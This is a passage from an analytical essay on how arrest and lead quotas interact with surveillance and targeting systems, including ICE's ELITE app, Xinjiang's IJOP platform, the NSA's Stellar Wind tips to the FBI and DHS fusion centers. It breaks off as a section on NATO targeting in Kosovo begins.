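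It is unclear whether the contract kept the minimum of 10,000 leads. EFF's account of the contract does not mention one. In answers to bidders from 2018, which ICE (2022) later released, the agency said that its pricing sheet gave a specific estimate of the hours and staff the program would need, and that it did not expect the contractor to build its own social media tool. A company paid for hours and staff earns nothing extra for an additional lead. But the original clause already relied on analysts, so ICE could have kept the minimum without rewording the clause, and a contractor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to meet a minimum even without a bonus.

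### The goal of 3,000 arrests a day

In May 2025, White House deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem demanded at a tense meeting that immigration agents seek to arrest 3,000 people a day. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported this from two people familiar with the meeting and said the number was triple the rate early in Trump's term. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, a dated log of immigration measures, lists the demand as a later development under an earlier report that ICE had told staff to increase arrests to meet daily quotas.

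Miller soon confirmed the number publicly, telling Fox News that the administration was "looking to set" a minimum of 3,000 arrests a day and that Trump would keep pushing for more, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Denies 3,000-a-Day Arrest Target as Court Limits ICE*. Tom Homan, Trump's border czar, said in July that there was no quota but that 3,000 was too low. He calculated that officers would have to arrest 7,000 people every day for the rest of the administration "just to catch the ones Biden released into the nation".

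Homan's arithmetic implies a total of about nine million people, since roughly 1,285 days of the term remained. He divided the number of people he wanted to arrest by the time left. The calculation did not account for how many addresses officers had or how many arrests they could prepare properly in a day. Netanyahu's reported demand for 5,000 targets also had little to do with the available intelligence, though Homan was speaking on the record.

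### What the government told the courts

The number came up in court in *Vasquez Perdomo v. Noem*, a case about ICE's tactics in which a lower court had restricted how officers could make stops. At a hearing on July 28, 2025, judges of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals asked whether ICE had to make 3,000 arrests a day, and the Justice Department replied in a letter dated July 30, Migrant Insider (2025) reported. In the letter, the government lawyer Yaakov Roth wrote that nobody had directed ICE's leadership or its field offices to meet "any numerical quota or target" for arrests, detentions, removals or other operations. He attributed the allegation to media reports quoting a White House adviser and acknowledged that the quotation may have been accurate, according to the letter as quoted by the radio station KTIK.

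The letter and Miller's remarks can both be true in a narrow sense. Naming a goal on television is not giving an order, and "looking to set" suggests that the decision had not yet been made. The letter is harder to reconcile with Axios' report, because Noem ran the department that ICE belongs to, and a demand from her is difficult to distinguish from a direction. Roth may have meant that no formal instruction existed. If Axios' sources were right, the letter was accurate only under a strict definition of directing someone.

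An ICE officer known in the transcript only as JB testified in 2025 that his team had received a "verbal order to target eight arrests per day", according to Techdirt's *ICE Officers Admit To Arrest Quotas During Court Testimony*. The government's lawyer objected when the other side called this a quota, but the judge overruled the objection.

An order for a specific team to make a set number of arrests in a day is a quota, even if nobody writes it down. JB's testimony is better evidence than most accounts of pressure in Gaza or Iran because he was speaking under oath about an order to his own team. But it covers only one team. ICE would need 375 teams making eight arrests each to reach 3,000, and the testimony doesn't show that other teams had the same order or that JB's supervisor based the eight on Miller's number. The supervisor may have chosen the number locally or given the order after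 Roth's letter, and in either case the letter could have been correct when Roth wrote it. If lawyers searched ICE's files for a quota, they would not have found one that was only spoken.

### ELITE and ImmigrationOS

JB's hearing also appears to have been the first time ICE disclosed in court that it uses ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), an app from Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System. 404 Media's *ELITE* reports that the app fills a map with people ICE might deport, opens a dossier on each one and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, and Fortune (2026) reports that these include data from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes.

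The score estimates how likely a person is to be at an address. It does not measure whether the person is deportable, dangerous or a priority, so the home of someone ICE has no reason to arrest can have a near-perfect score. Even when officers use the score only to locate people, a team under a quota can accept lower scores to find enough of them. In a hypothetical example, a team that needs eight arrests has ten addresses, each with an 80% chance that the person is there. It should find eight people and visit two wrong homes. On another day it has only five such addresses, which should yield four people. To find four more, it has to try ten addresses at 40%. It then visits 15 homes in total, of which seven should be wrong.

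404 Media also found that ICE uses the app to look for places where many people it might detain could live. The outlet published the app's user guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. In a passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the guide instead calls ELITE a tool for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets". The map can serve both purposes, but for a team that has to make eight arrests by evening, a street with twenty ordinary targets is more useful than one dangerous man across town. It is unknown how often teams chose targets this way.

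DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) describes the tool much more modestly, as AI that reads addresses out of messy records such as rap sheets and warrants, saving officers time and giving them better leads. The department lists it as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". High-impact is the government's label for AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety and therefore needs extra safeguards. The lower rating is defensible if an officer confirms each address before acting on it, but less so if officers use a map of those addresses to pick a neighborhood to raid.

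Palantir is also building ImmigrationOS, an AI platform to "track immigrants' movements", under a $30 million contract that runs through 2027. Palantir and DHS did not respond to Fortune's questions about how ICE uses ELITE, and no lead quota is publicly known for either tool.

### Contracts for leads, addresses and social media

ICE buys much of its lead work from outside companies, and its procurement documents contain several kinds of numbers.

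| Document | What ICE specified |
|---|---|
| Extreme Vetting task description, 2017 | At least 10,000 leads a year |
| Answers to bidders for visa vetting, 2018 | Estimated hours and staff |
| Draft contract for social media leads, 2025 | At least three analysts and a shift lead on duty at all times at one center |
| Request for help tracing addresses | 10,000 to 1,000,000 people to locate, with possible incentive pay |

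ICE's request for help with tracing people (skip tracing) comes closest to payment by results. ICE asked companies to estimate costs for an initial list of 10,000 people, growing in steps of 10,000 up to 1,000,000. It said it was "exploring an incentive based pricing structure" and asked companies what they would add to or remove from its proposed incentives. This was a request for comments, so the signed contracts may have different terms.

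Payment by result can be better than a lead quota, because a company paid only for correct addresses loses money on wrong ones. It works only if ICE checks the addresses independently, for example by recording whether officers found the person there. A company that confirms its own results has an incentive to count doubtful addresses as correct. Either way, the company has no financial reason to ask whether a person belongs on the list, since ICE supplies the names and the payment depends only on the address.

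The social media draft (ICE, 2025) sets staffing levels for a targeting center that runs around the clock. Reader Supported News' *ICE Building Social Media Surveillance Team to Hunt People Down* describes nearly 30 analysts across two centers who work to tight deadlines and whose findings go straight into ICE's main Palantir database. A deadline for each case is a throughput goal, and an analyst who is still unsure at the deadline has to send something.

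ICE has also returned to the predictive software it gave up in 2018. In its *Statement of Objectives* (2025), dated May 18, ICE asks for data scientists to build predictive models and for help "identifying potentially criminal and fraudulent behavior" before it happens. The wording is broader than in 2017 and concerns crime and fraud, which are easier to define than a contribution to society. The objection about rare events still applies to the rarest crimes on ICE's list, such as terrorism.

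Some of ICE's contracts do include accuracy requirements. For a data subscription that supports its targeting staff, ICE required the vendor to have both software and trained analysts examine the data "to reduce the number of false positives" it passed on. But that clause, too, sets no maximum error rate.

### How the goal could change who ICE arrested

Every arrest counts equally toward the goal of 3,000, whether the person has a murder conviction or no criminal record. People with convictions are often easiest to find in jails and prisons, and ICE can't increase the number held there. Once officers have taken most of them into custody, they increasingly have to make additional arrests at homes, on streets and in workplaces, where fewer people have records.

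The share of arrested people who have convictions can then fall even while officers arrest more of them than before. Suppose, in an invented example, that ICE makes 1,000 arrests a day, and 500 of the people have convictions. It then triples its arrests to 3,000, of whom 900 have convictions. The share falls from 50% to 30%, and among the added arrests it is only 20%:

(900 − 500) / (3,000 − 1,000) = 400 / 2,000 = 20%

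The number of convicted criminals arrested rose by 80%, but four in five of the additional people arrested had no conviction, so officials and critics could each cite an accurate figure.

Immigration law allows ICE to deport many people who have never committed a crime, so these additional arrests can be correct even when the person has no conviction. A false positive, comparable to a wrongly identified militant, would be the arrest of a citizen or someone else whom ICE had no lawful ground to arrest. The share of arrested people with convictions does not measure how often that happened, but it does measure how far ICE moves from arresting dangerous people toward arresting anyone deportable. That shift corresponds to widening the definition of a target in Gaza.

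On his first day back in office, four months before Miller and Noem's reported meeting, Trump revoked the Biden administration's enforcement priorities, which had directed officers toward people who posed a threat to security or public safety. Officers could have started arresting more people without criminal records that week, before they had the goal. The goal probably pushed them further toward such arrests, since a team that needs eight arrests has little reason to spend the day on one difficult case. JB's testimony makes this plausible but doesn't show how his team's arrests changed. ELITE may have made it quicker to find people of every kind, but the national arrest figures can't separate its effect from other causes. A better test would compare teams that had a daily arrest goal with similar teams that did not, before and after each began using ELITE.

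Increased staffing can also raise arrests, even if officers apply the same standards as before. In the summer of 2026, ICE told its top officials to put 80% of their officers on arrest operations and to have as many as possible working seven days a week, two US officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The reported instructions did not set a required number of arrests. Arrests surged, and agency leaders sent emails applauding the latest numbers. Marcos Charles, the head of ICE's deportation branch, thanked staff for a weekend of "remarkable operational results".

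## Xinjiang's policing platform and the lists it produced

ICE's address app helps officers find people the agency already wants to arrest. In Xinjiang, a region in northwestern China, the authorities use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) that also picks which residents to investigate. They send the names to local officials through the platform, and in 2017 many of those residents were sent straight to detention camps. The camps held mainly Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people of nearly 11 million, and members of other Muslim minorities.

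### What the platform collects and flags

The most detailed description of the platform is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). With help from a Berlin security company, the organization reverse-engineered a November 2017 copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the central system. Because the researchers had no password and didn't connect to the servers, they could see the app's instructions to officials but not how the central system chose names.

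The platform gathers data from street cameras, checkpoints, gas stations, electricity meters and devices that identify nearby phones. Officials add more during home visits, including a person's blood type, car color and religious status. The platform's app lists 36 "person types" for special attention. A few have some connection to security, such as people who know how to make explosives. Others include people who collect money for mosques "with enthusiasm", people who have stopped using a smartphone, and households that use an unusual amount of electricity. The app also treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

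James Mulvenon, an expert on Chinese government documents, called the platform a machine-learning system that replaces human judgment. But Human Rights Watch found that much of it seemed to run on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else, though the organization could not tell whether the central system did more advanced analysis. The authorities can get more names from such rules by adding another one and treating everyone who fits it as a lead, without having to lower a score threshold.

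### Tasks, scores and filler reports

The central system sends an official an "investigative mission" that gives a person's details and the reason for the alert. The official questions the person or their family and picks an explanation from a menu. For high electricity use, the choices include new appliances, renovation, being a farmer and "no explanation". The official then records whether the police should investigate further.

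The app's "my score" screen rates officials on their progress with these tasks, and its "leader supervision" screen lets superiors check on the people below them. Human Rights Watch could not see how the app calculated the score. Clearing a resident presumably completes a mission just as reporting the resident to the police does, so the score is evidence of pressure to handle more cases, not of a reward for detentions. But officials still had reason to avoid clearing people, because the security campaign also detained officials whom the authorities considered disloyal. Those from ethnic minorities were especially at risk.

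Authorities in Ürümqi, the regional capital, were trying to weed out "filler" tips that police and citizens had submitted to inflate their numbers, according to The Intercept's *Millions of Leaked Police Files Detail Suffocating Surveillance of China's Uyghur Minority* (2021), which draws on a leaked police database. In one week of April 2018, police in a neighborhood of about 30,000 people searched 2,057 phones and scanned 935 faces. They found no suspects but sent in 237 intelligence reports. Some of these may have been useful, since tips can come from other sources, but they still averaged about six for each of the precinct's 40 small police stations.

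In another case in the database, police received an order from the platform to investigate a WeChat group offering free travel. They picked up one man, who had never heard of the group, and wrote that "we do not have any suspicion". They still confiscated his phone, arranged for someone to watch his household and entered a record about him in the system, apparently because of his sister's religious activities.

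### One week in June 2017

In November 2019, ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, published leaked Chinese government papers known as the China Cables. They include four bulletins about the platform. One of these, the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), covers June 19 to 25 in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. That week, the platform sent local governments the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons".

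| What happened | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Officials "temporarily unable" to detain them | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not explained | 419 | 1.7% |

"Education and training" meant the camps. Another leaked document, a manual for running them, sets a minimum stay of one year, though some former detainees report that the authorities released people sooner. Officials thus detained two-thirds of the people on the list, and 89% of those for whom the bulletin records an actual measure:

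(15,683 + 706) / (15,683 + 706 + 2,096) = 16,389 / 18,485 ≈ 89%

The command issued the bulletin on the last day of the week it covers, so officials received the names, checked them and detained more than 16,000 people within seven days.

The table has no row for people whom officials investigated and cleared. Some of the 419 may have been cleared, but the command did not count them separately, so nobody reading the bulletin could tell how often the platform was wrong. The command did list reasons why checks had failed. Some people had moved away or died, and some phones and identity cards were in other people's names. Officials also found civil servants and university students "difficult to handle". Many of these reasons suggest bad data, but the command called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered a search for those whom officials could not find. It did allow a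 civil servant with no apparent problem to settle the matter by writing a guarantee.

Detention rates varied widely by prefecture. Officials detained 92% of the people flagged in Hotan, 68% in Kashgar, 58% in Aksu and 32% in Kizilsu. The lists may have differed, and in Kashgar officials failed to detain 4,156 people, a quarter of the list there. Still, the gap between Hotan and Kizilsu suggests that being flagged did not by itself determine whether someone was detained, and that local officials, or the orders they received, strongly influenced the outcome. The prefecture totals add up to 200 more than the stated 24,412, probably because of a clerical error, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

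The list also responded to a request from a senior official, whose name is garbled in the English translation but who was probably Zhu Hailun, Xinjiang's top security official. After a visit on June 19, the official had called for the region to push data to the prefectures "actively and quantitatively" and to track the results. In a handwritten note on the bulletin, Zhu told local party and police chiefs to "increase the intensity of examinations" and report back. This is written volume pressure from a named superior, but neither the note nor the bulletin sets a number of people to detain.

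### The Chinese government's reply

When the Guardian asked about the leak, Chinese officials dismissed the papers as "pure fabrication and fake news". In a reply that ICIJ published, the Chinese embassy in London said Xinjiang has no detention camps and that no such documents or orders exist. It described the sites as vocational centers for preventing terrorism, where trainees learn Mandarin, law and job skills. It said trainees can go home regularly and have full personal freedom. The embassy also said there were thousands of attacks between the 1990s and 2016, and none in the three years since the policy began.

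Mulvenon judged the documents "very authentic" and said they match the templates for classified Chinese papers. A skilled forger could copy the format, but many former detainees have independently described the camps. The claim of full freedom conflicts with the leaked manual, which requires double-locked dormitory doors and measures to prevent escapes.

The violence behind the argument about terrorism was real. Rioters killed nearly 200 people in Ürümqi in 2009, and attackers killed dozens more in several Chinese cities from 2013. But even if the policy stopped the attacks, that would be little evidence that the lists were accurate, since a government that detains enough people will catch some dangerous ones. The government said in March 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. By the bulletin's count, officials in the south sent more people than that to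 the camps in a single week.

### The evidence for detention quotas

The leaked documents are the best evidence that the platform's lists led to detention, but none of the four bulletins is reported to contain a detention quota. Human Rights Watch quotes other official papers with the instruction that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Such an instruction can put more pressure on staff than a quota, because it sets no number of detentions that would be enough.

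The evidence for actual percentages comes from local officials who answered calls from reporters at Radio Free Asia (RFA), a broadcaster funded by the US government. In RFA's *Nearly Half of Uyghurs in Xinjiang’s Hotan Targeted For Re-Education Camps*, from 2017, a village police officer in Qaraqash county, in Hotan, said that superiors had told his department in an online conference to detain 40% of the population. The order had no deadline. His village had 2,060 residents:

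people to detain = 0.4 × 2,060 = 824

people sent to camps so far = 82, or 4% of residents

The department had reached a tenth of its target, which the officer said was the best rate in the township. An official in a neighboring village confirmed there was a target percentage but did not give the number. In Kashgar, another officer said that he had received no number for detentions but that his station had to punish 80% of those arrested "severely". This quota applied to the outcome of cases and was set before anyone had examined them. The station had imprisoned 33 of 46 people, or 72%, and the officer said the other 13, who were in camps, could still go to prison if evidence turned up.

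These statements are fairly strong evidence for a few places. The officials were describing orders they had received, and they had little to gain by admitting them to a foreign broadcaster. RFA's *Nearly Half of Xinjiang Village's Residents Sent to 'Political Re-Education Camps'* reports that the party secretary of the same township also described a county order to target 40%. But RFA's *One in 10 Uyghur Residents of Xinjiang Township Jailed or Detained* quotes an official in another township who denied having a 40% quota and admitted only to an unspecified target. The evidence for the whole region is much weaker. RFA mentions reports of similar quotas elsewhere but gives no details, and later accounts of a 40% order in southern villages may just repeat its interviews. The orders were also spoken, as was the ICE team's order to make eight arrests a day.

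Testimony from Zhang Yabo, a former policeman, supports the existence of quotas in a later period. Adrian Zenz, a researcher at an American anticommunist foundation, interviewed him for *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended* (2026). Zhang served in Hotan, gave Zenz documents to verify his career and has let journalists publish his name. Zenz writes that local authorities received strict quotas for short detentions in early 2023 and that officials searched the previous ten years of residents' lives to meet them. Missing a flag-raising ceremony or owning dumbbells could lead to up to 15 days in custody. Officials were in effect reusing old entries, as the American commanders reportedly did before the strike on Minab, but many of these entries recorded conduct that had not led to detention at the time. Zenz gives no figure for the quota and quotes no order, so the account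 is good evidence of how officials behaved but weaker evidence of what their superiors demanded.

### How the list and the demand reinforce each other

A village officer who has to detain 824 people needs names, and the platform can supply each name with a reason for detention. The officer's superior can also use the platform to see how many names the officer received, and can ask about each person still at home. The officer risks little by detaining a harmless person, but releasing someone who later commits an attack could end the officer's career.

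Detentions then produce further leads. The app tells officials to investigate relatives of people newly held for endangering security, and relatives of people whom the platform is already monitoring. If officials kept detaining 67% of the people flagged, as they did in that week of June 2017, each detention would have to add only 1.5 new names for the number of detentions to keep growing:

1 / 0.67 ≈ 1.5

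Real growth would be slower, because families overlap and officials would probably detain fewer relatives than original suspects.

The same party body produced the lists and oversaw the agencies that acted on them, so an officer who thought a list was wrong would have had to complain to the organization that produced it. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that Xinjiang's Political and Legal Affairs Commission manages the platform and has used it to assign millions of investigations, according to RFA's *Report documents extensive grassroots policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang* (2021). *Policing East Turkistan*, by the advocacy group Uyghur Human Rights Project, adds that the commission also oversees the police, courts and prisons and directs the agencies that run the camps.

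No public document shows that anyone added a rule to the platform to meet a detention quota. The timing in Hotan hints at a link, since the village officer dated the 40% order to mid-June 2017, just before the week when the prefecture detained 92% of the people on its list. But the officer said his department had to look for religious people, such as young men with beards, and didn't mention the platform. Officials could have met such a quota using paper lists, and the order to take everyone "who ought to be taken" could have filled the camps without a quota.

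### What later evidence changed

Later leaks have made the reported scale more credible. ChinaFile's *Public Security Minister's Speech Describes Xi Jinping's Direction of Mass Detentions* (2022) analyzes an internal speech from June 2018 that supports estimates of one to two million people interned. The speech also points to President Xi's active support for the campaign and for spending on more detention space, so it is unlikely that overzealous local officials caused the detentions on their own. In 2025, the Associated Press reported in the Denver Gazette on leaked emails from Landasoft, the company behind the Ürümqi police database. It found that Landasoft had copied IBM software to build a predictive policing platform that tagged hundreds of thousands of people as potential terrorists. IBM said it did not know its older systems were being abused. It is unclear how Landasoft's platform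 relates to the IJOP, which a state-owned military contractor supplied.

Zhang's testimony suggests that officials under pressure don't always exaggerate. He says that in 2019 he saw county officials hide the true number of people in the camps from their superiors. They had carried out the detention orders, but a high total could make a county look unstable and bring punishment. Zhang estimates that a quarter of the adults in his village went to the camps, well short of 40%. He also says that in early 2020 the authorities ordered local security forces to destroy every file on them. If he is right, even the region's leaders may not have known how many people they had detained.

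## Tips from NSA phone surveillance and reports from fusion centers after 2001

In January 2006, the FBI checked a random sample of the tips it had received from a secret surveillance program and found that 1.2% had made a real difference to its search for terrorists in the United States. Few agencies have measured the results of their leads this directly.

The tips came from a program code-named Stellar Wind, run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. President George W. Bush authorized the program on October 4, 2001, and it initially ran without court orders. The main public account is an originally classified review by the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009), the agencies' internal watchdogs. The government released it in April 2015, with many passages blacked out, after The New York Times sued. The Justice Department's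 inspector general's office (DOJ OIG) later announced a version with more text declassified.

### From a foreign number to a field office

An NSA analyst began with a phone number linked to al-Qaeda or a related group and searched call records for numbers that had been in contact with it. The analyst could then look up the contacts of those contacts. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, but not what anyone said. An automated "alert list" also checked for new contacts.

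The number of steps from the first phone works like a threshold. If every phone had 40 contacts and none overlapped, the first step would yield 40 numbers, the second 1,600 and the third 64,000. The president's authorizations did not forbid a third step, but NSA analysts decided that going beyond two was not useful. The agency, which held a very large collection of phone records, estimated in 2006 that its analysts would see only one in four million of them.

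The NSA passed phone numbers of interest, mostly American, to a small unit at FBI headquarters. Staff there checked each number against the FBI's databases and sent it to the field office for its area. They told agents that the tip came from "an established and reliable source", without naming the NSA, and that agents could not use it in court. The earliest tips went out under the file number of a drug investigation, which confused some field offices. For about a year from February 2002, one analyst handled all the phone tips, working hours she described as "ridiculous".

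Headquarters labeled each lead. An "action" lead required the field office to investigate, a "discretionary" lead let the office decide whether to investigate, and a lead "for information" required no specific response. In the first months, nearly every phone tip was an action lead. Later, headquarters generally used that label for numbers the FBI did not already know or that it considered a high priority.

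The NSA also rated each tip for the strength of its connection to terrorism, but the FBI's labels did not follow the ratings closely. About half of the leads sent to the Detroit and Seattle offices were action leads. Nationally, only 5% of the tips from call and e-mail records had what was apparently the top rating (the word is blacked out). Agents therefore had to investigate many numbers that the NSA considered weaker. Giving priority to numbers unknown to the FBI makes sense for finding new suspects, but those include nearly everyone's number.

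To investigate an action lead, agents usually searched government and commercial databases, asked state and local agencies to do the same, and sometimes interviewed the phone's user. Interviews in Seattle revealed an innocent explanation for several tips. People abroad who had no phone at home were calling relatives in America through a prepaid service at local shops. A suspected terrorist might well have used the same foreign number as these callers. An FBI agent could clear up such an error by talking to the person. The Israeli officer B. said that a similar problem, phones changing hands, caused most of Lavender's mistakes in Gaza.

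Many agents thought the tips contained too little evidence to justify opening an investigation, which they had to do before demanding a subscriber's name from a phone company. Two changes in 2003 removed this obstacle. Headquarters began sending the demands itself, using national security letters, which need no judge's approval. The attorney general also created a category called a threat assessment, which let agents look into a person without opening an investigation. Headquarters issued the letters from a type of file that FBI policy did not allow for this purpose, although the Justice Department's inspector general found no deliberate attempt to evade the rules.

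### How the FBI arrived at 1.2%

In the first years, the FBI had little basis for judging the tips because it did not require field offices to report what they found until October 2004. It did the study after The New York Times revealed part of the program in December 2005 and Congress began asking questions.

About 30 analysts had a week to trace what happened to each tip in the sample. They counted a tip as a "significant contribution" if it led the FBI to identify a terrorist or recruit a source who could report on terrorists, or if it led the United States to deport a suspected terrorist. A second analyst and then the head of the unit had to agree. One tip that qualified led to a person with "definite ties to terrorism" who later pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

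According to the inspectors general, the 1.2% came from a sample of tips from October 2001 to December 2005. TheBlaze's *Classified Report Reveals How a Government Lawyer Discovered a Secret NSA Surveillance* (2015), citing The New York Times, wrongly applied it to tips from 2001 to 2004. The sample size is blacked out in the 2015 version of their report, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error from it.

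| What happened to the tips in the sample | Share |
|---|---|
| Headquarters never sent them to a field office | 28% |
| A field office received them but reported no result | 22% |
| A field office reported a result | about 50% |
| of which the FBI judged significant | 1.2% of all tips |

The analysts counted the first two groups as not significant. If they are left out, the rate doubles:

significant share of tips with a reported result = 1.2 / 50 = 2.4%

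If the tips without a reported result were as useful as the rest, the overall figure would rise from 1.2% to about 1.7%:

1.2 + (0.024 × 22) ≈ 1.7%

Other choices also lowered the result. A tip that caused an office to open a full investigation did not count unless one of the three outcomes followed. The analysts had started with a broader definition and narrowed it, partly to finish within the week. Offices did not have to report on discretionary leads, so the study missed most of them. These leads often concerned people already under investigation and sometimes added useful evidence.

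But the FBI also counted some tips generously. It included one about a person whom a field office was already investigating, on the grounds that the tip had helped connect that person to terrorism. The study did not assess whether the FBI would have reached the same result without the NSA, so the 1.2% figure does not show what share of the tips the FBI needed.

A second study, also in January 2006, examined every e-mail address the NSA had provided since August 2004 and found that none had made a significant contribution. E-mail addresses were a smaller and less important part of the program, making up only about 12% of the tips in the first sample. Some of the investigations were still open, and some tips had only just reached the field offices. The result is therefore weak evidence about the phone tips.

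The 98.8% of tips that were not significant were not all false positives, since a person may have had a real connection to a suspect without the FBI learning anything useful from it. But most leads turned out to have no connection to terrorism, and none of the agents interviewed about their work on the tips could recall opening an investigation because of a threat assessment.

### What agents and their superiors thought of the tips

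The head of the headquarters unit told investigators it was "uncomfortable" to hear little from the field except, "You're sending us garbage." The NSA complained that it received too little feedback to improve its analysis.

The agents' main objection was that the tips lacked detail. They often did not know how many calls there had been, how long they had lasted or who else used the foreign phone. When they phoned headquarters to ask, the analysts could only repeat that the source was reliable. One supervisor said that headquarters had made the field offices into "insurance carriers", responsible for investigating every number without the information to decide which ones mattered. Another said that very few of the tips would have been a priority without the program's special status.

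Agents also complained that headquarters was sending them numbers they already had. One headquarters analyst thought this was usually a misunderstanding. A tip might include a new foreign contact for a known number, but an agent who didn't know that the NSA was involved could easily miss what was new. This secrecy made the tips less useful, so a former section chief had proposed telling the head of each field office about the program.

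Robert Mueller, the FBI director at the time, defended the program. He told the inspectors that a low "percentage of hits" was no reason to write off a program, and that after September 11 his philosophy was "no lead goes unaddressed". The first of these arguments is sound. In an invented example where each lead takes four hours, 1,000 leads would take 4,000 hours and produce 12 significant results:

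4,000 / 12 ≈ 333 hours per result

That is about two months of work for one agent, which seems a reasonable amount of time to spend identifying a terrorist. The actual time could have been much longer or shorter, and a fair comparison would include what agents could have found by spending it on other leads. Mueller's rule that the FBI must address every lead is harder to defend, because it gives managers no way to say that a source has sent too many weak ones.

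FBI officials also argued that an investigation should count as a success if it kept a plot from forming. This may sometimes happen, but officials could make the same claim for any program that sends agents to question people.

Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA when the program began, defended it differently. He said the FBI had treated the tips as "something certain" when they were only "narrow threads", and that the program had helped show that terrorists were less embedded in the United States than people had feared. Ruling people out can be valuable, but finding few terrorists is good evidence that there are few only if the search would have found any others. This search began with numbers the NSA already suspected, so it could easily have missed a group that had no contact with them. The program also had a downside for the people ruled out, because the FBI generally kept what it had learned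 about them, which could include their employer, foreign travel and family members.

The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that the program "generally played a limited role" in the FBI's counterterrorism work, though it had value in some cases. Investigators examined five cases that officials often cited as successes. In one that the NSA had recommended as an example, the FBI's Counterterrorism Division replied that no tip from the program had factored into the investigation. The inspector general thought the program might still have played some indirect role. The FBI's leaders were more positive. They considered the program "of value", based partly on the study that produced the 1.2% figure.

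### High volume without a known quota

The total number of tips is blacked out, but the inspector general called it substantial. The inspector general's account of how the FBI handled the tips gives no indication of a quota or of rewards for producing more. ICE's minimum of 10,000 leads a year for its contractor has no known equivalent here.

The headquarters analysts compiled reports for senior FBI officials on how many tips they had sent out, how highly the NSA had rated them, and what had become of them. The reports were meant to show how the program was contributing. At one point, supervisors also told the analysts to contact the head of every field office about unfinished leads, which put pressure on the offices to deal with tips they had already received.

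Several decisions reduced the number of tips. The NSA stopped at two steps, though it could have gone further, and FBI headquarters held back 28% of the tips in the sample because they seemed insignificant. The analysts said they got better over time at removing weak tips. Staff who needed to produce more tips would probably have limited and screened them less.

Fear of another attack is a better explanation for the volume. In the first months, the analysts were trying to detect a second attack that many people thought was imminent, and anyone who held back the one tip that mattered would have had to explain a terrible mistake. The NSA also did not have to do the interviews. Half of the leads in 2005 went to ten field offices, whose agents had to find time to investigate them.

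### Fusion centers and their reports

Fusion centers, which also expanded after the September 11 attacks, are intelligence offices run by state and local governments with staff, training and money from the Department of Homeland Security. They collect information from police and other agencies and share it with the federal government. People wrote most of their reports and chose what to include, so the reports are a useful comparison with the phone numbers the NSA found by searching call records.

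In October 2012, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the results of a two-year examination, which found that the centers had done little to combat terrorism and had threatened civil liberties, as described in Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012). Its investigators reviewed 610 draft reports that the department had prepared from the centers' information between April 2009 and April 2010. Reviewers at the department had cancelled 188 of them:

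188 / 610 ≈ 31%

They cancelled many of these drafts because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules protecting Americans' privacy. One center wrote about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, and others reported on Americans who spoke at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*. Of the 386 unclassified reports the department published from the period, only 94 had any connection to terrorism. A new review process, introduced in 2009 to protect privacy and civil liberties, stopped most of the troubling drafts but delayed reports by months, which would make even an accurate warning about a suspect much less useful.

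The subcommittee also found evidence that the department judged the officials who wrote these reports by how many they filed, and did not evaluate the reports' quality. An official judged this way has a reason to write up something like a reading list when there is little else to report. The finding links counting to people's careers more directly than anything in the account of Stellar Wind. It is evidence of volume pressure, although it does not establish that each official had a quota.

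The 610 drafts amount to only about 47 a month, or less than one per state. A person needs time to write a report, while an analyst can get thousands more phone numbers almost immediately by adding a step to a search of phone records. The fusion centers therefore show that judging staff by the number of reports they write can coincide with poor reports even when the total is small, though the short training given to the department's staff also contributed. The NSA's program produced many weak leads with no known reward for producing more.

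The department rejected the subcommittee's findings. It called the investigation outdated and inaccurate, and said it focused too much on the reports and ignored how local governments benefit from working with federal intelligence officials, Security Magazine reported. The complaint that the investigation was outdated has some merit, since the drafts were more than two years old at publication and the department could have improved its methods since then. The complaint about its focus is a fair objection to judging the whole program by its reports, but it does not defend the reports themselves. The government's own estimates of federal spending on the program ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion.

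The full Senate Homeland Security Committee denounced its own subcommittee's report and said fusion centers had played a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases", according to the ACLU's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark*, which criticized the committee's response. Homeland Security officials had also credited the centers with helping to uncover a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway.

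That plot came to light during the months the subcommittee studied, but its investigators found no report from the period that had uncovered a terrorist threat. A center could still have helped with the case, because an analyst can search a local database for the FBI, or tell an agent about a suspect over the phone, without filing an intelligence report. The department's count would have missed that work, and an official who wanted a good evaluation would have had less reason to do it.

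## The search for 2,000 targets in Kosovo and the bombing of the Chinese embassy

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on March 24, 1999, to stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in the province of Kosovo. Most of the alliance's leaders expected Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, to give in within days. When he didn't, NATO ran short of targets its member governments would approve, and General Wesley Clark, the American who commanded its forces, reportedly pressed planners to come up with 2,000. On May 7, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had proposed the building as a target, believing it belonged to a Yugoslav arms agency.

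### A short list and a demand for a long one

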